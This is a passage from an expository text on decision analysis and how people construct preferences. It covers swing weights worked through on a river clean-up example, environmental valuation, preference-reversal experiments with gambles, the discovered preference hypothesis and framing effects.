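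These answers have implications that the analyst can check. If the habitat swing is worth 2.5 times the cost swing, and the cost swing is worth twice the jobs swing, then the habitat swing should be worth five times the jobs swing, and the analyst asks the resident whether it is. The ratings also imply that the resident would be indifferent between restoring 40% of the habitat for $200 a year and restoring none at no cost. A resident who is unwilling to pay $200 for that has to change one of the earlier answers. For people who dislike numbers, a method called MACBETH offers verbal categories, from "very weak" to "extreme", and its software finds a scale that fits the answers.

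The ranges have to stay fixed because people may not adjust their ratings when a range changes. Suppose the analyst had measured cost only from $40 to $120, the bills under the two plans. The swing would shrink from $200 to $80, so its rating should fall from 40 to 16, and the comparison between the plans would come out as before. But a resident who felt that money was as important as ever might leave the rating at 40, and that alone would put the wetland plan ahead. This mistake is common. Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts who don't know the theory set weights by importance alone, and in the experiments reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, people ignored the range when they rated importance directly.

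### Adding up

The total value of a plan *x* with *n* attributes is

*v*(*x*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*x*₁) + *w*₂*v*₂(*x*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*x*ₙ),

where *x*ᵢ is the plan's level on attribute *i*, *v*ᵢ is the value function for that attribute, and *w*ᵢ is its swing weight. The weights add up to 1.

| Attribute | Weight | Dredging: value | Dredging: weight × value | Wetland: value | Wetland: weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
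| Habitat restored | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.5000 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| Cost per household | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1000 | 0.8 | 0.2000 |
| Jobs lost | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.1250 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.6625 | | 0.6375 |

Dredging scores 0.025 higher. Since the $200 swing in cost is worth 0.25, that lead is worth $20 a year, and the plans would tie if dredging cost $140.

A lead this small calls for sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the ranking changes. If the resident had rated the cost swing at 50 instead of 40, the plans would have tied, and any higher rating would have put the wetland plan ahead. A rating of 28 for jobs would also have produced a tie. The result also depends on the shape of the value function. If restoring the first 40% of the habitat were worth as much to the resident as restoring the other 60%, with straight lines between those points, the wetland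 plan would lead by 0.690 to 0.683. Few people could confidently rate a swing at 40 rather than 50. The resident has therefore learned that the two plans are close according to the resident's own values, and which judgements would need more thought to separate them.

### When values can be added

The formula lets a good score on one attribute make up for a bad score on another at a constant rate, which is legitimate only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. This means that, for any group of attributes, if one combination of levels *a* is at least as good as another combination *b* when the remaining attributes are fixed at some levels *r*, it must be at least as good for every *r*. So if the resident would pay $50 for another tenth of the habitat when no jobs are at stake, they should also pay it when twenty jobs would be lost. With three or more attributes, and some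 technical assumptions, preferences have an additive value function exactly when this condition holds. With two attributes, a separate condition is needed on how trade-offs at different levels fit together.

Mutual preferential independence guarantees that a suitable set of value functions exists, but the usual questions may not identify it. Dyer wins the argument with Smith on this point. The usual questions treat each attribute by itself, so they also require difference independence, meaning that an improvement on one attribute is equally large whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a stretch of life by multiplying its quality by the square root of its length and by a term for consumption. These preferences are mutually preferentially independent, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Asked for the quality halfway between 0.2 and 1,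 the person would naturally say 0.6. In the correct additive version, which uses logarithms, the halfway point is about 0.45. An analyst who used 0.6 and added up the scores could rank the person's options wrongly.

Morton makes the same point with an extreme case. In an additive model, perfect health for no time would still get full points for quality. Health economists therefore multiply length of life by its quality, which gives the quality-adjusted life year. The river analysis could have a similar problem if a resident minded job losses more when bills were high, because a family without a wage can't pay them. The analyst would then have to redefine the attributes, perhaps by combining bills and jobs into one measure of household hardship, or abandon the additive model. Smith and Dyer advise analysts to check both conditions, and note that several published applications mention only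 the first.

### Arguing with the result

Suppose our resident thinks the near-tie is wrong because dredging is obviously better. The analyst asks what lies behind this reaction rather than overruling it. The resident may be thinking of the families who eat the fish, which would be safe after five years under the dredging plan and after twenty under the wetland plan. The table doesn't include this, so the analyst adds a fourth attribute, years until the fish are safe, with a range of 0 to 20. The resident rates its swing at 60, and dredging now leads by 0.69 to 0.46. Or the resident may realise that the feeling came mostly from a photograph of dead fish, and decide to keep the original table. Morton says that there is no right answer when objectives conflict, and that the model is there to help people explore the problem and reach a considered decision. Morton and Fasolo warn that clients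 who discover that their judgements are inconsistent may be upset enough to reject the whole analysis.

A sceptic could object that someone who can't choose between two river plans is no better able to say that one swing is worth 40% of another. Analysts reply that the trade-off is unavoidable, because anyone who picks a plan makes it implicitly. They also cite research, reviewed by Gregory and colleagues, showing that people simplify more as a problem gets more complex, usually without realising it, and that their overall judgements depend on fewer considerations than they claim. The psychologist Robyn Dawes combined this with findings that simple sums of people's judgements of the parts accurately predict the value of the whole when that value is already known. He recommended trusting judgements of the parts over judgements of the whole, while economists have tended to recommend the opposite.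 The findings about known values are encouraging, but they may not apply to a case like the river, where nobody knows the value of the whole.

### Architects, not archaeologists

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic wanted to use this method to put a money value on damage to nature. Under American law, companies that release pollutants can owe damages for harm to lakes, fish and wildlife, and in 1989 a federal appeals court gave surveys of what people would pay the same standing as evidence from their behaviour. The designers of these surveys assumed that respondents already had a sum in mind, and tried to uncover it without disturbing it, as archaeologists would. Gregory and colleagues doubted that such a sum existed, and wanted the designers to act as architects who help respondents build "a defensible expression of value".

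When people build a new value for something like a lake, there is no existing value or market price to check it against. Gregory and colleagues therefore proposed using five criteria to judge the procedure that produced the value.

First, the method should accommodate the many dimensions of value. Environmental goods matter to people for their beauty, their wildlife, their religious meaning and the livelihoods they provide, among other things. A survey that asks for one overall sum leaves respondents to remember all this unaided. Some surveys describe a project at length, but Gregory and colleagues complain that the descriptions cover facts that experts chose, when the designers should first have found out which aspects people care about.

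Their second criterion concerns refusals. In one study of air quality, 35% of respondents declined to name a sum or said they would pay nothing, even though their answers on other scales showed that they valued cleaner air highly. Many of these people may think somebody else should pay. Gregory and colleagues would ask how valuable the improvement is and let voters or the courts decide who pays. They concede that some people would still refuse, because they find it repugnant to put numbers on nature or distrust the agency running the study.

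A good method should also exclude irrelevant considerations. People would probably demand more compensation for a spill by a chemical company they detest than for the same damage from a natural cause. Under the law on damages, blame isn't part of the lake's value, but nobody can subtract it from a single overall sum. If blame has its own branch on the value tree, the analyst can remove that branch.

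Fourth, the method should separate facts from values. Fischhoff and Lita Furby had listed in detail what respondents need to know before they can name a meaningful sum. Gregory and colleagues agreed that this information would help but doubted that ordinary people could absorb it all. They joked in a footnote that the list might really have been meant to show that the task was impossible. Their own method leaves factual estimates, such as how many fish will die, to scientists and asks citizens to judge how much those deaths matter.

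The last criterion is to ask the right question. Suppose a factory has polluted a lake, some of the damage is permanent, and a court needs to know how much the factory should pay. If surveyors ask residents what they would pay for clean water, residents may answer that it was already theirs. If surveyors ask how much compensation they would accept, nothing stops residents from naming an enormous sum, because the damage remains whether or not anyone pays. If surveyors ask what they would pay to prevent a similar spill, the answers depend on the residents' incomes, even though it is the factory's means that matter.

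To meet these criteria, Gregory and colleagues would replace the large survey with three to ten groups of three to seven people, chosen to cover the range of opinion, from environmental campaigners to the local chamber of commerce. Each group would build a value tree, and the analyst would merge the trees into one that everybody accepted as complete. The lowest level of the tree would contain concrete measures, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach. Respondents would score 2,000 and 4,000 dead fish separately, so they could hardly overlook the difference. Because all scores end up on a common scale, a single known price, such as what a fishery loses with each ton of fish, is in theory enough to convert the total into dollars. In the river example, the cost attribute makes this conversion possible. The resident's weights imply that restoring another tenth of the habitat is worth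 $50 a year, although nobody asked the resident what they would pay for it.

The groups would probably arrive at different totals. The analyst would then identify which judgements caused the disagreement and go back to ask whether each group could accept small changes that would bring the totals closer. This step gives the analyst considerable influence. When Gregory and colleagues wrote, they knew of nobody who had used the method to price environmental damage.

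### Energy policy in West Germany

Analysts had already tried a similar approach on a public policy question. *Structuring West Germany's energy objectives* (1987) describes interviews with leading representatives of nine organisations, including the Catholic and Lutheran churches, the trade union federation, the industry association and a nature society. The researchers built a value tree for each organisation and combined the nine into one. The combined tree could include an objective even if some organisations gave it little weight, so groups that disagreed about energy could still agree on the list of objectives.

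In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel (1990) then tested whether members of the public could go through the whole procedure. They held two "public value forums" on long-term energy policy with selected West German citizens, each combining a focus group with multiattribute elicitation. The citizens supplied the values, and experts supplied the factual assessments of the policies. Participants also judged the policies intuitively, so the researchers could compare these judgements with the results of the formal models.

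The two conflicted substantially. Participants were keen to resolve the inconsistencies and did so before the forum ended, tending to move towards more moderate policies. They also felt comfortable with the procedure, which counts against the worry that ordinary people would find it too technical.

Scoring plausibly favours moderate options because it counts every objective, which helps options that do fairly well on all of them. A person who judges a policy as a whole may instead go by the objective uppermost in their mind and prefer the policy that does best on it. In Morton and Fasolo's example of choosing among five London flats, the winner, with 65 points out of 100, is not the cheapest, closest or most spacious, and the cheapest comes last with 38. But the forum participants may also have moved towards moderate options simply because they had two conflicting answers in front of them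 and chose something in between. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the forums with groups that discussed energy for just as long without scoring anything.

The forums were expensive and slow, and Keeney and colleagues concluded that they would mainly suit small groups of opinion leaders and stakeholders, not large representative samples. *Using Value-Focused Thinking and Multicriteria Decision Making to Evaluate Energy Transition Alternatives* describes a more recent German project that worked with professional stakeholders and energy experts to compare four paths for the country's energy system up to 2030. *Acceptable Input* makes a broader case for decision analysis wherever the public takes part in policy. It argues that such participation is legitimate only if people can understand the issues and form their own positions, and that interactive elicitation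 helps them see what their values imply in a specific setting.

### A building code

If measuring a preference is a kind of construction, it should be possible to set standards for doing it well. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, proposed a "building code". A city's building code requires precautions against known causes of building failure but leaves the choice of what to build to the architect. Similarly, Payne and colleagues describe faults that can occur while people construct a preference, and offer guidelines for reducing them.

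Research on judgement had already identified many errors to guard against. In work that Gregory and colleagues cite, people gave a minor attribute more weight when they had clear information on it for every option but incomplete information on the other attributes. Irrelevant details impaired their judgement, and they approached a decision differently when the information came in words rather than numbers. A leaflet that gave precise habitat figures for both river plans but mentioned jobs for only one could therefore distort residents' weights even if every statement in it were true. Describing both plans on every attribute would be a sensible precaution.

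Payne and colleagues add that the code has to depend on whether the measurement is for design or prediction. A forecast of the town's vote has to account for the lopsided leaflet, since residents will have read it. If the council wants to design a plan that serves residents well, it should remove the leaflet's influence. Similarly, Gregory and colleagues would exclude anger at a polluter from a damages claim, but that anger belongs in a forecast of how people will vote on the clean-up. A quick survey and a long interview can therefore disagree without either having failed. The council may need both, because a plan that suits residents' considered values is of little use if they will vote it down.

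*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports first steps towards putting the code into practice. People learn the elicitation tasks, practise them on a familiar decision, and then think through the real problem more deliberately. The procedure was meant to counter the prominence effect, a tendency to give the most important attribute more weight when choosing between options than when adjusting one option to match another. Two managers of oyster habitat tried it, and their weights appeared to be free of the effect. But they were professionals working on their own subject, which is a much easier test than asking a town's residents about river mud they have never thought about.

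## Do people have a preference before they are asked?

A psychophysicist who asks residents to rate the river plans assumes they already have a preference, while a decision analyst allows that they may still have to form one. These assumptions are hard to test with river plans, so most of the evidence comes from gambles. An experimenter can state a gamble's odds and payoffs completely, and people can evaluate it in several response modes within an hour.

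### Two bets in a casino

Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, took a laboratory experiment to a Las Vegas casino. They offered patrons pairs of bets like these, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- **P bet:** 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips, 1/12 chance of losing 24
- **$ bet:** 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips, 10/12 chance of losing 5

The P bet has the better probability of winning and the $ bet has the bigger prize. On average they pay the same:

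P bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips

$ bet: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 13.17 − 4.17 = 9 chips

A player could sensibly prefer either bet, depending on their taste for risk, but procedure invariance requires them to put a higher price on the bet they prefer. Each player first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. About half chose each bet, but 88% put the higher price on the $ bet. The figure was 87% among players who had chosen the P bet, so it must have been about 89% among those who had chosen the $ bet. A player's choice therefore barely predicted which bet they would price higher.

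People who stick to such answers can lose money indefinitely. Suppose a player prefers the P bet but prices it at 8 chips and the $ bet at 20. The experimenter sells the player the $ bet for 20 chips, swaps it for the P bet, and buys the P bet back for 8. The player has lost 12 chips without playing either bet. Economists call this a money pump, and Slovic reports that some participants in an earlier study kept giving answers that exposed them to it.

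The abstract of *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, describes experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Grether and Plott listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws of the earlier studies, including that psychologists had run them, which might have made participants behave oddly. In their own experiments, they offered special incentives, controlled for the order of the tasks, let people say they were indifferent, checked whether people were bargaining, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, people still reversed their preferences. Other economists raised the payoffs or put the cash on a desk in front of the participant. Displaying the cash lowered the rate of reversals somewhat, but many remained.

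### Where the reversals come from

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tested whether reversals come from circular preferences or from prices that disagree with choices. They had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum between their prices for the two bets. For the player who chose the P bet but priced it at 8 chips and the $ bet at 20, the sum could be 12 chips.

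| 12 chips or the $ bet? | 12 chips or the P bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $ bet | 12 chips | Circular preferences |
| 12 chips | 12 chips | $ bet overpriced |
| $ bet | P bet | P bet underpriced |
| 12 chips | P bet | Both prices wrong |

About 10% of the reversals were circular, and the other 90% broke procedure invariance. Overpricing of the $ bet accounted for nearly two thirds. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is higher than the player's choices imply. Slovic points out that the term does not imply that the choice is the true preference and the price is a mistake.

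Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, saw two weaknesses in this diagnosis. Participants' earnings depended on which bet they had priced higher, so they had no reason to get the exact prices right. And a fixed sum reveals circular preferences only if it falls in the right range for that person.

In their first experiment, Loomes and Pogrebna inferred the value of each bet from people's choices rather than from stated prices. Each of 101 people chose between a 30% chance of £40 and sure sums from £4 to £12, and between a 70% chance of £15 and the same sums, with every pair repeated four times over the session. Someone who took a bet 16 times out of 36, for example, was taken to value it at about £7.50. Only 10 of the 101 people had inferred values that strictly contradicted their direct choices between the two bets. But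 when the same people stated their values directly, they showed the usual strong pattern of reversals.

This result supports the 1990 diagnosis on the main point, although Loomes and Pogrebna found that people overpriced both kinds of bet. They also found that people were quite orderly both when choosing and when pricing. It is hard to explain this if people answer at random or use one ranking for both tasks.

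### Why prices and choices differ

Tversky and colleagues explain the overpricing by scale compatibility, meaning that a feature of an option gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A price and a prize are both sums of money, but a player has to convert a probability into money before it can affect the price. Someone pricing the $ bet may start from the 79-chip prize and adjust down for the low chance of winning, but not far enough.

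If this is right, people should reverse less often when the prizes are not money. Slovic describes a test that used prizes such as a week's pass to every cinema in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. The rate of reversals was 41% with money prizes and 24% with the others. Compatibility therefore seems to contribute to reversals, but many of them must have some other cause.

The same explanation predicts reversals when there is no risk. Given a choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% of people took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher immediate cash value on the later one. In another study, in which a computer recorded what people looked at, those who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. Those who did not reverse showed little difference.

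The prominence effect suggests that choices are also biased, so researchers cannot rely on them to correct the prices. In a 1975 study, Slovic had people adjust pairs of options until they were equally good, for example two typists who differed in speed and accuracy. Some time later, the same people chose between the matched options. If they had been indifferent, their choices should have split about evenly, but they tended to pick the option that was better on the more important attribute.

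Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic later found a much larger effect with two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people were asked to choose, 67% chose that programme. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. For example, if someone wrote $40 million as the cost of the programme that saved more lives, this implied that they would prefer the cheaper programme at the actual cost of $55 million. By this measure, only 4% preferred the programme that saved more lives.

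People who are asked to choose seem to look for a reason they can defend, such as "it saves more lives," while filling in a figure makes them trade lives against money. A resident comparing the river plans might likewise choose dredging because it makes the fish safe sooner, but then name a sum well below $120 when asked what bill would make dredging and the wetland equally good. In an experiment that Slovic describes, people compared cleaner air with a better computer, and 41% chose the air but gave the computer a higher dollar value.

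### Real but vague

People may have preferences about such things, but only rough ones. In the casino, a sensible price for the P bet is at most 12 chips, its largest prize, while a price for the $ bet could be as high as 79. Someone unsure about both bets therefore has much more room to overprice the $ bet. MacCrimmon and Smith, whose proposal Loomes and Pogrebna discuss, thought this could produce the lopsided pattern without any special bias towards money.

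Even apparently circular preferences may result from wavering. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who are equally likely to choose the $ bet or the P bet. When offered a rather generous sure sum, each chooses the $ bet over the cash 27% of the time and the P bet over the cash 7% of the time. The chance of choosing the $ bet over the cash, the cash over the P bet, and the P bet over the $ bet is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13%. The chance of the opposite circle is 0.07 × 0.73 × 0.5, or about 3%. A researcher would see about 13 people choose in the first circle and 3 in the second, and might report a systematic violation of rationality, although the people's underlying preferences contain no circle.

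Opinion surveys have a version of this problem. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse (1964) examined a panel of Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected by chance. Answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, which suggests that people's opinions were not gradually changing. Converse concluded that on some issues a minority held firm opinions and most others answered more or less at random. These random answers became known as non-attitudes.

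His figure of thirteen in twenty would result if 30% of people had fixed opinions and 70% tossed coins, since 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65. It would also result if everybody had a fixed leaning and reported it correctly 77% of the time, since 0.77² + 0.23² is about 0.65. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 for something closer to the second account, and blamed vague questions for much of the instability. A third interview does not help to distinguish the two accounts, because under both of them just under half of people would keep to the same side throughout. The accounts differ slightly at a fourth interview, when 39% would still be on the same side under the first account and 36% under the second.

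### Arbitrary but consistent

Researchers can at least detect non-attitudes by asking the same question twice. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) described answers that would pass that test. Business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and said whether they would buy various goods for that many dollars. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

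Yet almost everybody offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. An arbitrary anchor had set the general level of each student's prices, but the student still priced the items in a sensible order. Judgements of the 34 causes of death had the same pattern, with stable ratios but unstable sums of money. An economist who saw only one student's prices would have no reason to suspect that a different identity number would have doubled or halved them.

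The size of the effect is in doubt. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) ran similar experiments with ordinary goods and lotteries and found only very weak anchoring. The keyboard prices may be an extreme case.

### The discovered preference hypothesis

Most of these experiments give people strange tasks they have never done before. A tourist who overpays for lunch on the first day in a new currency still has a preference between lunch and money, and will probably pay less by the end of the week. Plott based a general defence of economic theory on this kind of learning in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), seventeen years after he had failed to eliminate preference reversals.

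*Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) describes the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that each person has coherent preferences that their decisions may not reveal at first. Biases can affect what people do when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough incentive and experience they make considered choices that reflect their stable preferences. On this view, a preference reversal in a single session shows that the person is new to the task.

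The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky had once said much the same. In their 1979 article introducing prospect theory, an account of how people choose among risks, they wrote that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them. Sugden observes that they offered no evidence for this and suspects that it was a tactical concession to economists.

Some evidence supports Plott's side. Chu and Chu put people whose choices and prices conflicted through a real money pump. They soon stopped reversing, even with new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that the lesson carried over to imaginary bets on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where nobody could lose money. This strengthens the evidence, because people who had learned only to avoid losing money would have had no need to be consistent in those bets. Cox and Grether used repeated auctions without a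 money pump. Slovic says that these auctions also eliminated reversals, but in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) more cautiously describe a less lopsided pattern of reversals and a smaller fall in their frequency.

Kahneman objected to Plott's division of labour, in which economics explains rational behaviour and psychology explains mistakes. He compared it to a science of vision that studied only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur as a cue to distance, and they use the same cue when they judge distances correctly. Similarly, if people overprice long shots because prizes and prices are both in money, the same process is probably part of how they price things in general, including when they get the price right.

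### Does training reveal a preference or install one?

A money pump makes people lose money for being inconsistent, but they can become consistent in more than one way. The player who chose the P bet and priced the $ bet higher can cut the price of the $ bet, raise the price of the P bet, or switch to the $ bet. Any of these stops the losses, whether or not it reflects what the player wanted. Most people cut the price of the $ bet. They could be correcting an error, as the 1990 diagnosis would suggest. But Cherry and Shogren found that people who had been through a real or imaginary money pump also tended to put lower values on long shots outside these tasks, so they may simply have become warier of long shots. Loomes and colleagues add that, outside confidence tricks, ordinary life rarely provides such training.

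Auctions are closer to ordinary life, but they can make people appear to be learning what they want. In a second-price selling auction, the person who asks the least sells at the second-lowest asking price. The announced price is therefore below what most people asked for. If people who are unsure of their values adjust their asking prices towards it, those prices fall from round to round. The $ bet's price can fall the most, because there is a wider range of reasonable prices for it. Reversals then become rarer, even if nobody has learned anything about their preferences. Loomes and colleagues call this movement towards the announced price a shaping effect, and note that it occurred in Cox and Grether's auctions.

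An experiment with coffee mugs poses a problem for Plott's view. Ten people at a time bid for mugs over several rounds. Bids rose when the auction rule set the announced price near the top of the bids, and fell when it set the price near the bottom. If people were discovering what a mug was worth to them, it is hard to see why the direction should depend on the rule.

Loomes and colleagues removed this bias by using the median price. Their 175 students traded each bet for six rounds, in groups of five or seven, and then chose between the two bets. The $ bet was a 19% chance of £18 and the P bet an 81% chance of £4.

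| Prices taken from | Chose P bet, priced $ bet higher | Chose $ bet, priced P bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

The pattern became less lopsided for selling prices, but the total number of reversals went up slightly in both kinds of auction. The students did respond to the market in other ways, since the gap between their buying and selling prices shrank. A supporter of Plott could fairly reply that six rounds is not many, and that the students didn't see any bet played out between rounds. Also, a market corrects only errors that cost somebody money, so only the people whose offers set the price should end up free of reversals, and the experiment had too few reversals among them for a useful test.

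Longer experience of the good itself may do more to settle preferences than experience of an auction. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) had 84 students evaluate something new to them, a set of annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and how much the listener earned. Some students read descriptions of the noises, some also heard them, some chose between pairs in which one was plainly better, and some chose between pairs with real trade-offs. All of them then compared ten new noises. Preferences settled fastest among the students who had faced trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that people construct preferences when they are new to something and that the economists' picture becomes more accurate with experience, which agrees with Fischhoff's view of when people have articulated values. But a stable preference at the end doesn't show that it was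 there at the start, because a student who has settled twenty trade-offs may just be applying the rule they hit on in the first few.

The river town's residents have less chance to practise than any of these participants, because the town will clean up its river only once. Even if Plott is right and every resident has a coherent preference about river mud, they will not get the repeated practice they would need to discover it, and a five-minute survey would question them while they are still beginners. Plott's hypothesis therefore supports surveys less than it supports decision analysis, which at least has people practise on trade-offs before asking for an answer.

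### What would decide between the views

Kahneman came to think that people can sometimes tell which of two conflicting answers is really theirs. In an email exchange that Sugden published, Kahneman described an informal test about people on their way to a play who have lost either their ticket or the same amount in cash. People who heard the ticket version first often said they would not buy another ticket, but changed their minds after hearing the cash version. People who heard the cash version first said they would buy a ticket and stuck to it. Since the changes went only one way, people seem to have regarded one answer as better founded. But in a problem about saving or losing lives, the wording alone changed people's answers. Those who noticed they had contradicted themselves were dumbfounded, and Kahneman concluded that they had no preference in that case. Sugden doubts that people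 have such steady views about which answers express their true selves.

A better test would give people different histories with the same unfamiliar good. An experimenter would randomly assign some people to start with a high anchor and others with a low one, and would vary the auction rule so that some saw high prices and others low. Everyone would then get the same long practice with real consequences. Because of the random assignment, any preferences people had beforehand should be similar on average across the groups. If practice reveals those preferences, the groups should end up with the same prices and rankings, and each person's choices should agree with their prices. If practice creates preferences instead, people in each group may become perfectly consistent while the groups' prices and rankings still differ.

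For sums of money, the evidence so far leans towards the view that asking installs the preference. The mug bids depended on the auction rule, and Loomes and colleagues cite a finding by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec that arbitrary anchors kept their influence in repeated markets. Rankings seem more stable, at least between two similar goods such as a keyboard and a trackball. They are much less stable when people have to weigh something important against money, as with the road safety programmes. The river plans involve the same kind of trade-off.

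Even if the groups converged, this would not prove that the preference existed before the residents were asked. People with similar basic values might build much the same preference whatever anchor they started from. The council would not need to know which had happened, since either way the answer would depend on the residents rather than the questionnaire.

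## What framing effects show about people's values

A framing effect, unlike a preference reversal, cannot come from the awkwardness of naming a price, because people give the same form of answer under each frame.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between a programme with a certain outcome and a risky one. One group read the outcomes as numbers of lives saved, and another read them as numbers of deaths.

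| Version | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | 1/3 probability that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 that none will: 28% chose it |
| Deaths (155 students) | "400 people will die": 22% chose it | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that all 600 will: 78% chose it |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so both groups were offered the same sure programme. The risky programmes were also the same. Yet the share choosing the sure programme fell from 72% to 22% when the outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives saved. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same shift among university faculty and doctors.

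Each student saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at most 22% would have chosen the sure programme under both descriptions and at most 28% would have chosen the risky one under both, so at least half would have changed their choice with the wording.

### Gains, losses and a reference point

Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift with prospect theory, which holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some neutral reference point. On this account, people who read that 200 will be "saved" tend to compare the outcome with 600 deaths and see a gain, while those who read that 400 will "die" tend to compare it with no deaths and see a loss.

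A value function *v* then gives the subjective value of each gain or loss. It is concave for gains, so saving the first 200 people feels like a bigger improvement than saving the next 200. It is convex for losses, so the first 200 deaths feel worse than the next 200. A square root has this shape. Taking *v*(*x*) = √*x* for *x* lives saved and −√*x* for *x* deaths, the four programmes come out as follows:

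- 200 saved for sure: √200 = 14.1
- 1/3 chance of saving 600: 1/3 × √600 = 8.2
- 400 deaths for sure: −√400 = −20.0
- 2/3 chance of 600 deaths: 2/3 × −√600 = −16.3

The sure programme has the higher value when the outcomes are gains, and the risky one does when they are losses. A square-root curve probably bends more sharply than a curve of most people's feelings would, but any curve of this shape gives the same two preferences.

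In prospect theory, people also give too little weight to moderate and high probabilities. A two-in-three chance of disaster therefore frightens them less than it should, and a sure loss looks worse by comparison. The value function is steeper for losses than for gains. This makes no difference in the disease problem, where each group compares only gains or only losses, but it matters elsewhere. For instance, the credit-card industry wanted shops to call the difference between their cash and card prices a cash discount rather than a card surcharge, because customers mind a surcharge more than missing a discount.

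Each additional gain or loss has less effect than the one before, a pattern that resembles Fechner's law of sensation. This account is therefore compatible with people having stable feelings about gains and losses. But a council that wants to rank two plans will get different rankings from the same stable value function if the wording changes the reference point.

### How large is the effect?

Later studies have found the same shift many times, though usually a smaller one. In a meta-analysis, Steiger and Kühberger (2018) estimated it at about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.52) after correcting for publication bias. Im and Chen (2022) analysed answers to the disease problem from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries and found an effect of 0.61 on a similar scale for comparing percentages, compared with about 1.05 for the original result. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral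 judgements, with 49,564 participants, and found an effect of 0.50 when different people saw each frame. There were signs of publication bias, so the true figure may be lower.

In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) reports an experiment with 1,697 participants who resembled the American adult population in most respects but were better educated. Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual wording, 23.8% chose the risky option when they read about gains and 47.5% when they read about losses.

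This gap of 23.7 percentage points is about half the original one. A slight majority still chose the sure option when they read about losses, so the wording changed many people's choices but not which option most people chose. By the same reasoning as before, at least 24% of choices would have changed with the wording, but up to 76% could have stayed the same.

### What a speaker's wording gives away

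Description invariance applies only to equivalent descriptions, and two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) call this information leakage in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. People tend to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so someone who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that it used to be full, even though "half full" describes the same amount of water.

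In one of the experiments they review, each participant sat in front of a full cup and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour half the water from the full cup into the empty one and then put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the edge of the table. Both cups now held the same amount, but participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had been full.

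A speaker's choice of frame also reveals what they think of the thing they are describing. When people were asked to describe a research team's record to a manager, they were more likely to describe it in terms of successes if they had read that the team was strong. A manager who gives more money to a team with "30 successes out of 50" than to one with "20 failures out of 50" may be correctly inferring that the speaker recommends the first team.

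Leong and colleagues (2017) tested whether the inferences people draw from a description's wording are enough to produce a framing effect. They told some people that a basketball player "made 40% of shots" and told others that he "missed 60% of shots". People who read "made" thought the player more valuable. A separate group estimated how a typical player shoots, and their estimates were lower if they had read "made". The researchers then gave a third group both percentages and one of those estimates. Even without a one-sided description, this group valued the player more when the estimate came from somebody who had read "made".

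People who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect, presumably because they already knew what a typical player scores. The wording of a medical question affected them as much as it affected everyone else, so they were not better at resisting frames in general.

These are strong results for attribute framing, in which people evaluate one thing described by a single percentage. They also suggest a way to reduce the framing effect. A resident who hears that fish will be safe in four out of five miles of river may infer that this is good compared with other rivers. If the interviewer gives the figure for a typical river, the resident has less to infer, and the wording should matter less.

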